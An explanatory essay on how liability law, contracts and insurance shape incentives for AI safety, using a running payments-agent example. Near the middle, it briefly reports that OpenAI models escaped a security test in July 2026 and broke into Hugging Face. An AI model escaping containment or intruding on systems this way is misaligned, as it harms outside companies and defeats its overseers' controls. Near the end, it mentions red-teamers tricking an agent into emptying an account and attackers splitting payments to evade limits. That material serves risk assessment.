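*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much a company can owe under product liability when the victims are bystanders. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he reached for a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't designed for. That restriction would have been a hedge, since drivers could have used the system in fewer places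 but it would have had fewer chances to fail badly.

In August 2025 a federal jury valued the victims' losses at $129m and put a third of the blame on Tesla, making its share of the compensation about $43m. The jury also awarded $200m in punitive damages against Tesla. The company's total of about $243m was almost twice the victims' losses, although the jury put most of the blame on the driver. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

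Punitive damages can make up for harm that never reaches a court, but this verdict came six years after the crash, and a company can't predict the next jury's award from this one. The case also depended on physical injury. Purely financial losses are much harder to recover. In 2019, California's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't sue for negligence over lost income alone. Companies with frozen accounts might face the same obstacle, so the firm in the running example could avoid paying most of the $500m in California as well as under the EU directive.

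### Companies that use AI

A company can be liable for an AI system it deploys even if it didn't build the system. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

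The decision gives a deployer a reason to check what its chatbot tells customers, but only as far as reasonable care requires. Losses this small also rarely reach a tribunal, so the airline has little financial reason to fix the chatbot unless doing so saves money in other ways, such as through fewer refunds or fewer lost customers.

California now bars a defence like Air Canada's. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. AB 316 matters most for AI agents, because their developers and deployers might otherwise blame the AI for an action that no person chose. The law creates no new duty, so a victim must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground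 for liability.

### How contracts move losses

Contracts often determine who pays when an AI system harms the company that bought it. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Business contracts commonly contain similar caps based on fees. If the payments firm in the running example paid its model developer $1m a year under such a cap, it could recover at most $1m from the developer, even if a fault in the model caused the whole $500m loss.

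Banks that offer AI agents can pass losses on in the same way. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. The EU directive does little to change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. For the losses it does cover, a company can't limit by contract what it owes the injured person.

Companies can still divide the cost of compensation among themselves. A manufacturer that has paid a victim can usually seek some of the money back from the maker of a faulty component. But under the directive, the manufacturer can give up that right in a contract with a small software company. This helps the small company stay in business, but leaves the manufacturer to check whether the software is safe.

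A cap on the developer's liability can sometimes be sensible. The payments firm knows its suppliers and can set spending limits, while the model developer may know nothing about either. If the firm bears the loss, it has a reason to add those controls. But it can't retrain the model or inspect most of the developer's tests. A developer that has shifted the cost of its model's faults to customers gains less from reducing those faults, unless customers will pay more for a better model.

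Contracts can't normally take away the rights of outsiders who never agreed to them, but developers can require customers to reimburse them for outsiders' claims. That promise is worth only as much as the customer's assets. If a deployer with $50m in assets promises to cover a $500m claim, the developer could still have to pay most of it.

### American statutes and bills

California has moved away from using liability to control the most capable models. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which focused more on liability. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that SB 53 limits penalties to $1m, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage. These penalties are for breaking the act's own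 rules and don't cap what victims can win in court.

A $1m penalty would add almost no financial incentive to choose the hedged design. Even if the lean firm were certain to face the penalty after each accident, it would pay an average of $10,000 a year in penalties, compared with $2m for the hedge. SB 53 could help indirectly, because published safety plans and incident reports may give victims evidence and show courts which precautions other developers take. Schwarcz and Wolff also think the reports could build up data on which safeguards work.

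The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further in making developers pay. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would restrict contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would settle the question in *Garcia* nationwide, but claimants would still have to prove that the product was defective or that the developer had failed in its duties.

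Other bills would give developers more protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to shield them from some lawsuits over errors made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails. This information could help a professional choose a more reliable tool, but a developer could keep a lean design as long as it disclosed the weaknesses.

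SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, concerns much larger disasters. It would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain catastrophes if the developers had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company that met those conditions would gain nothing in court from further precautions, even cheap ones. In the running example, a firm with this protection would go back to choosing between $10m and $8m a year.

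The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told officials to draft a national law that would override some state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The White House's proposals of March 2026 included a ban on states penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress adopted that ban, developers could have less to gain from making their models harder to misuse.

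### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Even a successful claim is worth little if the company can't pay. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It faced suits from families and one from Kentucky's attorney general, who alleged that the company had used children's personal disclosures to improve its model without proper parental consent.

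Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability drives AI companies out of business. According to a declaration by its chief executive, reported in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), computing cost $10m a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3m a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8m to $9m a month. One court filing lists possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, alongside high costs, as causes of its cash shortage. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings also describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

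Character.AI's bankruptcy is better evidence of how little may be left for claimants. Investors had valued the company at $1bn in 2023. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50m. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), reports that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand and models in early December 2026 with a bid of just over $32m. Of that, $24.7m was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20m, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

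Together the two bids come to a little over $52m, close to the assets of the $50m firm in the running example. About $44.7m of that is cash, before bankruptcy costs. Those costs and any secured loans are normally paid first. People with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. If $20m were left for $100m of claims, for example, each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar.

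The actual share is still unclear. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't specify how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company seeks to sell the assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, so claimants would generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer. Jones notes that the buyer's opening offer included taking on some liabilities as well as paying $10m in cash, so some creditors may recover more. Claimants could also get money from insurance or a solvent co-defendant.

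State attorneys general have asked the judge to exclude sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. Jones points to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Such an order can affect even a company with no cash, because it takes away the asset the company hoped to profit from. However, destroying the models would leave less to sell, and so less money for the people the models harmed.

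## Do insurers make the firms they insure safer?

When a firm such as Character.AI runs out of money, the people it harmed may go unpaid. Liability insurance helps them because the insurer can still pay after the firm fails. Its effect on safety is less certain. Insurance reduces what the firm's owners would lose in an accident, but the insurer makes more money when accidents don't happen.

Legal scholars disagree about which effect is usually stronger. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often act as private regulators, because they work out which precautions are worth their cost and reward policyholders who take them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout notes that even the sceptics accept that insurance sometimes makes firms safer, though they dispute how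 often and under what conditions.

### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

Suppose the owners in the running example can pay the full $500m. Under strict liability they choose the hedged design, which earns $7.5m a year, compared with $5m for the lean design. Now suppose an insurer that can't tell the two designs apart offers to cover the whole loss for $2m a year. With this insurance, the lean design would earn $8m and the hedged one $6m. The owners would buy the policy and switch to the lean design, and expected harm would rise from $0.5m to $5m a year. The insurer would lose money at that price. If it raised the premium to $5m to cover the expected harm, the owners would do better to drop the insurance and return to the hedged design.

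Insurers can limit moral hazard with a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays itself. With a $50m deductible, the hedge would save the owners $0.45m a year, far less than the $2m it costs. The deductible would have to exceed $222m for the hedge to save more than it costs, and the firm would then bear almost half the loss. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible is just the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small charges can have a disproportionately large effect on behaviour, but the experiment he cites involved patients with health insurance, not companies.

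Insurers can also influence how a firm handles the risks they do cover. They can charge less for a safer design, inspect the firm, or make cover conditional on certain precautions. For example, an insurer might cover a payments firm only if its AI agent has a spending limit, and could refuse a claim if the firm had switched the limit off.

Some insurers pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. A fire-resistant roof also protects the houses next door, so an insurer that covers most of a street gains more from it than the owner does. American car insurers, for example, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes that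 the ratings prompted.

Competition between insurers weakens these incentives. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that an insurer may pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because it didn't pay for the work. The car insurers avoided this problem by sharing the cost, but Trout considers such cooperation the exception.

### Compulsory cover in the running example

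A firm that couldn't pay for an accident has little reason to buy insurance, so a government that wants such firms insured has to require it. Suppose the law requires it and an accident would cost the owners nothing beyond their premiums. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a premium that reflects risk equals the policy limit multiplied by the chance of an accident.

| Annual profit after the premium | Lean design | Hedged design |
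|---|---|---|
| $100m limit, premium based on risk | $9m | $7.9m |
| $250m limit, premium based on risk | $7.5m | $7.75m |
| $500m limit, premium based on risk | $5m | $7.5m |
| Any limit, flat premium of $2m | $8m | $6m |

With a $100m limit, the lean firm pays a premium of $1m and the hedged firm pays $0.1m. The hedge costs $2m and saves only $0.9m in premiums, so the lean design is still cheaper. With a $250m limit, the saving rises to $2.25m and the hedged design becomes slightly cheaper. The hedge pays for itself only if the limit exceeds $222m, which is also the amount that owners without insurance would need to have at stake. Under a flat premium, or any other flat charge, the lean design is $2m cheaper at every limit.

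Real premiums fall between these extremes because insurers can see only some of the differences between firms. At a $250m limit, premiums would have to reflect at least 89% of the true difference in risk for the hedge to pay for itself ($2m divided by $2.25m). At a $500m limit, they would have to reflect only 44%, so a higher limit makes up for less precise pricing.

Even so, actual discounts may be too small. Trout and colleagues put the largest discounts for good security at about 25% in cyber insurance, which covers hacking and computer failures. In nuclear insurance, premiums can differ by up to about 40% depending on what engineers find. A lean firm with a $500m limit would pay a $5m premium. The hedged design carries 90% less risk, but a 25% discount would save only $1.25m, which is less than the hedge costs, and a 40% discount would save exactly $2m.

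An insurer that can't price the difference could still refuse to cover the lean design. The owners would then have to add the hedge or close if insurance is compulsory, but they could carry on uninsured if it is voluntary.

### Where insurance could do most

To assess insurance, Trout first looks for reasons why firms in a given market would take too little care without it. If liability already gave firms the right incentives, insurance could only weaken those incentives. He then asks whether insurers in that market have the means and the motive to correct the problem.

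A shortage of assets is the best-known reason firms take too little care, but Trout identifies several others. Governments may rescue an important industry after a disaster. Managers often stay in a post only a few years, so a very rare accident will probably happen under someone else. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and competitors can copy the results. People also tend to treat very small risks as zero, or believe their own firm is safer than average.

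Insurance can correct for a mistaken belief about risk even when a firm could pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose the owners have $500m but think the lean design's annual risk is 0.2% rather than 1%. They think the hedge would prevent only $0.5m of expected harm a year, so they don't add it. An insurer that covered the whole loss and knew the true risk would charge $4.5m more for the lean design, so adding the hedge would save the owners money whatever they believed. But they would think this insurance was overpriced and would refuse it if they could, which is one reason Trout gives for making it compulsory.

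Trout expects insurance to do the most good where accidents are large and rare and harm outsiders, because firms face little pressure from customers or past experience to prevent such accidents. Insurers also have more reason to make an effort when losses are large. With small claims, an insurer can offer limited cover, wait for data and adjust its prices. A $2bn loss is too large to learn about that way, so the insurer has to study the danger before it sells the policy. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200, which also forces them to think about extreme losses. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100m get disproportionate attention.

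The type of insurer and the type of risk also matter. Specialised insurers tend to know more about the risks they cover. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, have a better record of preventing losses than insurers owned by outside investors. Insurers do worse when claims arrive decades after the harm, as they did with asbestos, because the careless firm may have closed by then. They also struggle with criminals who adapt to new defences and with technology that changes quickly, and AI presents both problems.

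Much of this framework rests on economic theory. Trout doesn't try to measure how large the corrections would be, and he calls for more empirical tests.

### Fuel tanks, workplaces and cars

Underground fuel tanks provide one of the clearest tests of risk-based premiums. For years, a Michigan state fund paid to clean up leaks, and owners of risky tanks contributed no more than owners of safe ones. When the state ended the programme, owners turned to private insurers, who charged according to risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, 2011) used 14 years of records from individual sites to compare leaks in Michigan with leaks in neighbouring states that had kept their funds. The switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. The paper estimates that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, a benefit worth more than $400m.

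The study compares cover with flat charges to cover with risk-based charges, so it doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. It does support the last row of the table, where a flat premium gives the owner no reason to add the hedge.

Trout cites the study as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but its figures work out at about $130,000 per leak, and he defines a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100m. Leaks were also common enough for insurers to learn from, and an insurer can check a tank's age and construction. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether insurance would help prevent a $500m accident of a kind that has never happened.

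Oil drilling is closer to the case of a firm that can't pay. When Texas began requiring drillers to post a bond or other security to prove they could cover clean-up costs, some of the smallest producers left the business. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that environmental damage fell among small firms, while most oil production was unaffected. Part of the benefit came from careless firms leaving, rather than from the remaining firms behaving better.

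Under workers' compensation, American employers must pay injured workers regardless of who was at fault, and most must buy insurance to cover these payments. Large employers' premiums depend heavily on their own past claims. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) and later work, Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi compared workplace death rates across states and industries with different levels of compensation. They estimated that deaths would have been as much as a third higher without workers' compensation. This estimate covers the combined effect of strict liability and insurance, so it can't show how much insurers reduced deaths. Employers who paid every claim themselves, and had the money to do so, would have had at least as strong a reason to prevent deaths.

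Car insurance, by contrast, seems to have made roads more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory. They used the timing of these laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. When the share of uninsured drivers fell by one percentage point, road deaths rose by about 2%. Laws that limited drivers' liability to one another raised deaths by about 6%, though Trout says that wider research on those laws has found no conclusive evidence of more accidents.

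Much of the difference between tanks and cars may be due to what insurers could observe. In the years that Cohen and Dehejia studied, a car insurer knew a driver's age and record but couldn't see how they drove each day. Many insurers now offer discounts to drivers who accept a monitoring device. Trout reports that Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) found that the drivers who accepted were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still while they were monitored. The insurer attracted safer customers, which is selection, and also got them to drive more carefully, which is prevention and accounts for the 30%.

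### Anaesthesia and nuclear power

Insurers can also improve safety by sharing what they learn from claims. After malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, American anaesthetists and their insurers set up the Closed Claims Project, which collects the confidential files of finished cases to find common causes. Many patients had been harmed because nobody noticed in time that they were short of oxygen, and the profession adopted stricter monitoring standards. Trout and colleagues report that doctors who followed the new practices paid 15–25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

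These before-and-after figures can't isolate the effect of insurance. Cheap devices that measure oxygen in the blood spread through operating theatres in the same years, and hospitals might have bought them anyway. A fall in the share of severe claims could also reflect growth in minor ones. The project's clearest contribution was information, since a single hospital has too few of these accidents for its staff to notice a pattern. AI companies could pool their incident reports for the same reason.

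Nuclear insurers inspect the plants they insure. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to outsiders, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium after inspections. The mutual that covers the operators' own losses insures only members of the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and grade plants. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers much of the credit.

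Insurers deserve less credit than that figure suggests. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering operators when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The operators set up the institute and the mutual only after the accident, when they realised that one careless plant could ruin the whole industry. They also had a regulator that could close them down. According to Trout, the institute once had a plant owner's senior executives removed by leaking damaging information to that regulator. Without the regulator, an insurer would have had to rely on its premiums and the threat to withdraw cover.

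### The dispute over cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI, because it covers software that changes quickly and failures that companies prefer to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to improve security. Insurers mostly assessed customers through long questionnaires, which showed whether a company used a safeguard such as encryption but not whether the safeguard was set up properly. Premiums depended mainly on revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little on premiums, and most of the benefit went to the insurer through smaller claims. Insurers that asked for more thorough checks risked losing customers to less demanding rivals.

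Insurers also learned little from their own claims. After a breach, they often supplied lawyers to manage the investigation, and the lawyers sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been missing, because victims could use it in court. Avoiding such records reduced the chance of a successful lawsuit, but it also kept insurers from finding out which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave the same way and to ask for symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

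Trout accepts that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety, and agrees that companies should have to disclose more. But he thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. They have also agreed on a few basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, where users give a second proof of identity as well as a password.

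He adds that even crude premiums can restrain a business. In the running example, a premium that rose with the number of services could stop the owner from opening the second one, whose expected harm exceeded its profit. It would not affect the choice between the lean and hedged designs.

The main statistical evidence for Trout's view is the variation in loss ratios, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Trout and colleagues ranked the 20 largest American cyber insurers by this measure. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the group grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, and that some insurers also did better by choosing customers carefully, requiring safeguards and giving security advice.

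The figures can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose careful companies lose $10,000 a year on average, careless ones lose $50,000, and every insurer charges $60,000. An insurer that accepts only careful companies will have a loss ratio of 17%, and one left with the careless companies will have a ratio of 83%, even if neither has prevented any attacks. If a wave of ransomware then doubles everyone's losses, the ratios become 33% and 167%, so the gap doubles although neither insurer has affected its customers' safety.

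Luck matters too, because each quartile contains only five insurers, and ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap between quartiles even if they all have identical customers. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging more or by hiring lawyers who defeat valid claims.

Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which losses among insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. This is better evidence because it compares changes over time and doesn't depend on what insurers charged. But companies that buy cyber insurance may be the ones that were already improving their security. A stronger test would follow companies before and after their insurer imposed a requirement, and compare them with similar companies whose insurers imposed no such requirement.

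Selection can still improve overall safety if companies need insurance to operate, because a careless company that every insurer rejects must then improve or close. Cyber insurance is mostly voluntary, so a rejected company can go without it, and its customers remain exposed.

### A narrow mandate for catastrophic risks

Trout proposes compulsory insurance only for the few companies that develop the most advanced foundation models. The insurance would cover specified catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons, with limits of about $2bn or more. Insurers couldn't exclude these risks and would need a strong financial rating. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent), because a captive has little independence and would probably share its parent's view of the risk.

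Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, so he has a professional interest in this market's growth. He says he finished the research before he joined and the company didn't fund it. His plan would also create fewer customers for such companies than the broad mandate he rejects, which would require many AI businesses to buy policies of around $100m covering all kinds of harm.

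He expects the broad version to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and wait for claims data on the rest. Another reason comes from the running example, where a $100m limit left the lean design $1.1m ahead even with perfect pricing.

High limits are much harder to obtain. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few would cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. He thinks they would probably refuse beyond about $500m. If a mandate required the payments firm to hold a $250m policy at 6%, the firm would pay $15m a year, more than either design earns, so both the hedged and the lean service would close.

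Trout would prefer a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, which could borrow their engineers and return any surplus to its members. If the developers failed to set one up, the government could make insurers provide the cover through a joint pool, probably at a higher price. Either body would specialise in a single kind of risk and cover most of the industry, so it would keep more of the benefit from any safety research it paid for. Trout argues that such a body can make useful estimates even with little data. Early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years.

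The mandate's premiums alone would do little to make a developer safer if it already has far more than $2bn to lose. If the developer judged the risk correctly, an accurate premium would only replace a loss that its owners already took into account. Any gain would have to come from inspections, shared research or a more realistic estimate of the danger. A mutual can provide these only if it is willing to tell its members that they are wrong, and its members might all be too optimistic in the same way. Peer pressure worked in nuclear power after an accident frightened every operator.

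A single insurer for the whole industry could slow progress on safety. Under a negligence rule, a new safeguard that becomes standard practice can make every firm without it easier to sue. Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer might therefore avoid research that would raise the standard, or oppose members who wanted to exceed it. Strict liability would remove that motive, because the insurer would pay for the harm whatever the rest of the industry did.

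## How is AI insurance sold and priced?

In late 2026, most insurance for AI accidents comes from older policies that may cover AI losses because their wording neither includes nor excludes them. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

Silent cover doesn't reward a hedged design, because a payments firm pays the same premium for its professional liability policy whether its agent has a spending limit or full control of the bank account. This works like a flat premium in the running example, where the lean design is then $2m a year cheaper than the hedged one.

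Insurers may also underestimate the risks they have taken on. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Customers can't be sure what their policies cover either. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review written with input from about 700 security chiefs then advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for what a rogue agent does.

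### The spread of exclusions

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, the office has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them using Verisk's own summaries. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

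The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses. This definition makes little distinction between a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could trigger the exclusion. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

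These figures overstate how much cover has disappeared, because a filing only gives an insurer permission to use the wording. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry’s AI Blind Spot*, also notes that not every insurer has put its exclusions into use.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, reported "very limited claim activity to date" for AI (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that insurers often won't be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Phillips adds that a broad exclusion could let an insurer refuse a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have an interest in opposing exclusions. Still, a company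 can't tell how much of a loss it would bear if it doesn't know whether its policy applies.

An exclusion applies equally to lean and hedged designs. A payments firm that can pay $500m itself may even choose better after losing cover, but a firm with $50m would still choose the lean design. The smaller firm would add the hedge only if customers refused to deal with an uninsured supplier and an insurer made the hedge a condition of cover.

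### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly, which the industry calls affirmative cover. Munich Re has sold one called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse. This kind of policy suits a tool that makes thousands of similar decisions, such as one that screens mortgage applications, because both sides can soon measure its error rate.

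Armilla's policies, backed by Lloyd's insurers, cover poor performance, false statements and breaches of regulations, up to $25m per customer. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, offers up to $50m. Other insurers add AI to existing policies, as CFC did across seven product lines in June 2026. Beazley requires customers to answer questions about how they govern AI.

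Coverage depends heavily on what an insurer can inspect. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy, for example, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not companies that use somebody else's service, such as ChatGPT. Most deployers are in the second group. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses from faults in the underlying foundation model, because one such fault could cause losses for many customers at once. A payments firm with that exclusion would have to show that its own set-up, rather than the model, caused the accident. Without detailed logs, neither the firm nor the insurer could establish the cause.

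All these limits are far below the $222m at which risk-based premiums would start to make the hedge pay for itself in the running example.

Insurers' main difficulty in covering AI is that they can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards work. Demand is less of a problem. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though they may not do so in practice.

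### Cover for the largest developers

Companies that build foundation models can buy larger policies, though not nearly large enough for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for new AI risks. If the harm and profits in the running example were a thousand times larger, a $300m policy priced exactly by risk would cost the hedged developer $2.7m a year less than the lean one, but the hedge would cost $2bn.

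Anthropic described the same problem to investors when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The company warned that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have to warn investors of many unlikely dangers, so these warnings don't indicate how likely such an incident is.

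The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse others without limit. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5bn copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive can set money aside for a loss, but the company's owners still bear it.

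### Standards as a condition of cover

An insurer that can't inspect every system itself can ask for a certificate. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards treat an agent that makes false statements. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, doesn't mention the problem. The US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends ways to measure and reduce it. STAR for AI, from an association of cloud security companies, has a general requirement to check a system's output. AIUC-1, the AIUC's standard, requires specific safeguards, and a system must pass tests by an outside body to be certified.

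AIUC-1 also requires new tests every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard just as often. ISO standards may go five years without a revision, and the models will have changed many times by then. A test result is more useful to an insurer than a certificate for good management, because it concerns how the system behaves. However, AIUC-1 doesn't cover the company that supplies the foundation model.

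The comparison discloses that three of its authors work for the AIUC. The company sells both the standard and the insurance, so it has an interest in persuading insurers to ask for certificates. If the standard were lax, though, the company would face more claims on its own policies.

American insurers have created a successful standard before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and its mark became a common condition of insurance. In 1996 the laboratory introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparks, and three years later the national electrical code required these devices. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though wiring and appliances also improved over those years. Unlike an electrical device, an AI agent can behave differently after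 testing, because its developer can replace the model inside it overnight.

### The pricing formula

For ordinary car insurance, an insurer can set premiums from millions of past claims. AI insurers have few claims, and the systems that caused them may no longer be in use. Trout and colleagues propose to fill the gap with tests of the current system. Their schematic formula is

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

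The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an accident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three adjust that figure for the system's design, the industry where it is used, and accumulation risk, which is the chance that one cause produces claims from many customers at once. Dividing by one minus the profit margin adds the insurer's profit.

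Suppose the lean payments agent makes a million payments a year, each with a one in 100 million chance of causing the $500m accident. That gives a 1% annual chance of an accident and an expected loss of $5m. If the three adjustments are all 1 and the insurer wants a margin of 20% of the premium, the premium is $6.25m. The hedged agent has a tenth of the risk, so its premium is $0.625m. After premiums, the lean firm earns $3.75m and the hedged firm earns $7.375m.

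Insurers can estimate severity partly from similar accidents that didn't involve AI. A leak of customer records costs about the same whether an employee or an AI agent causes it. Insurers can also use evidence from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. If testers can trick an agent into emptying an account, the insurer learns how bad an attack could be.

Failed attacks are weaker evidence, since a cleverer tester might succeed. An insurer can rely more on limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. If the bank's software rejects any payment above $10,000, it will do so even if an attacker has completely fooled the agent, unless the attacker can also change the limit or split the payment into smaller ones.

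To estimate the probability of failure, Trout and colleagues suggest performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails at realistic tasks. These work for common errors. For example, if an agent pays the wrong supplier on one in 10,000 invoices, a trial of 100,000 invoices should produce about ten mistakes.

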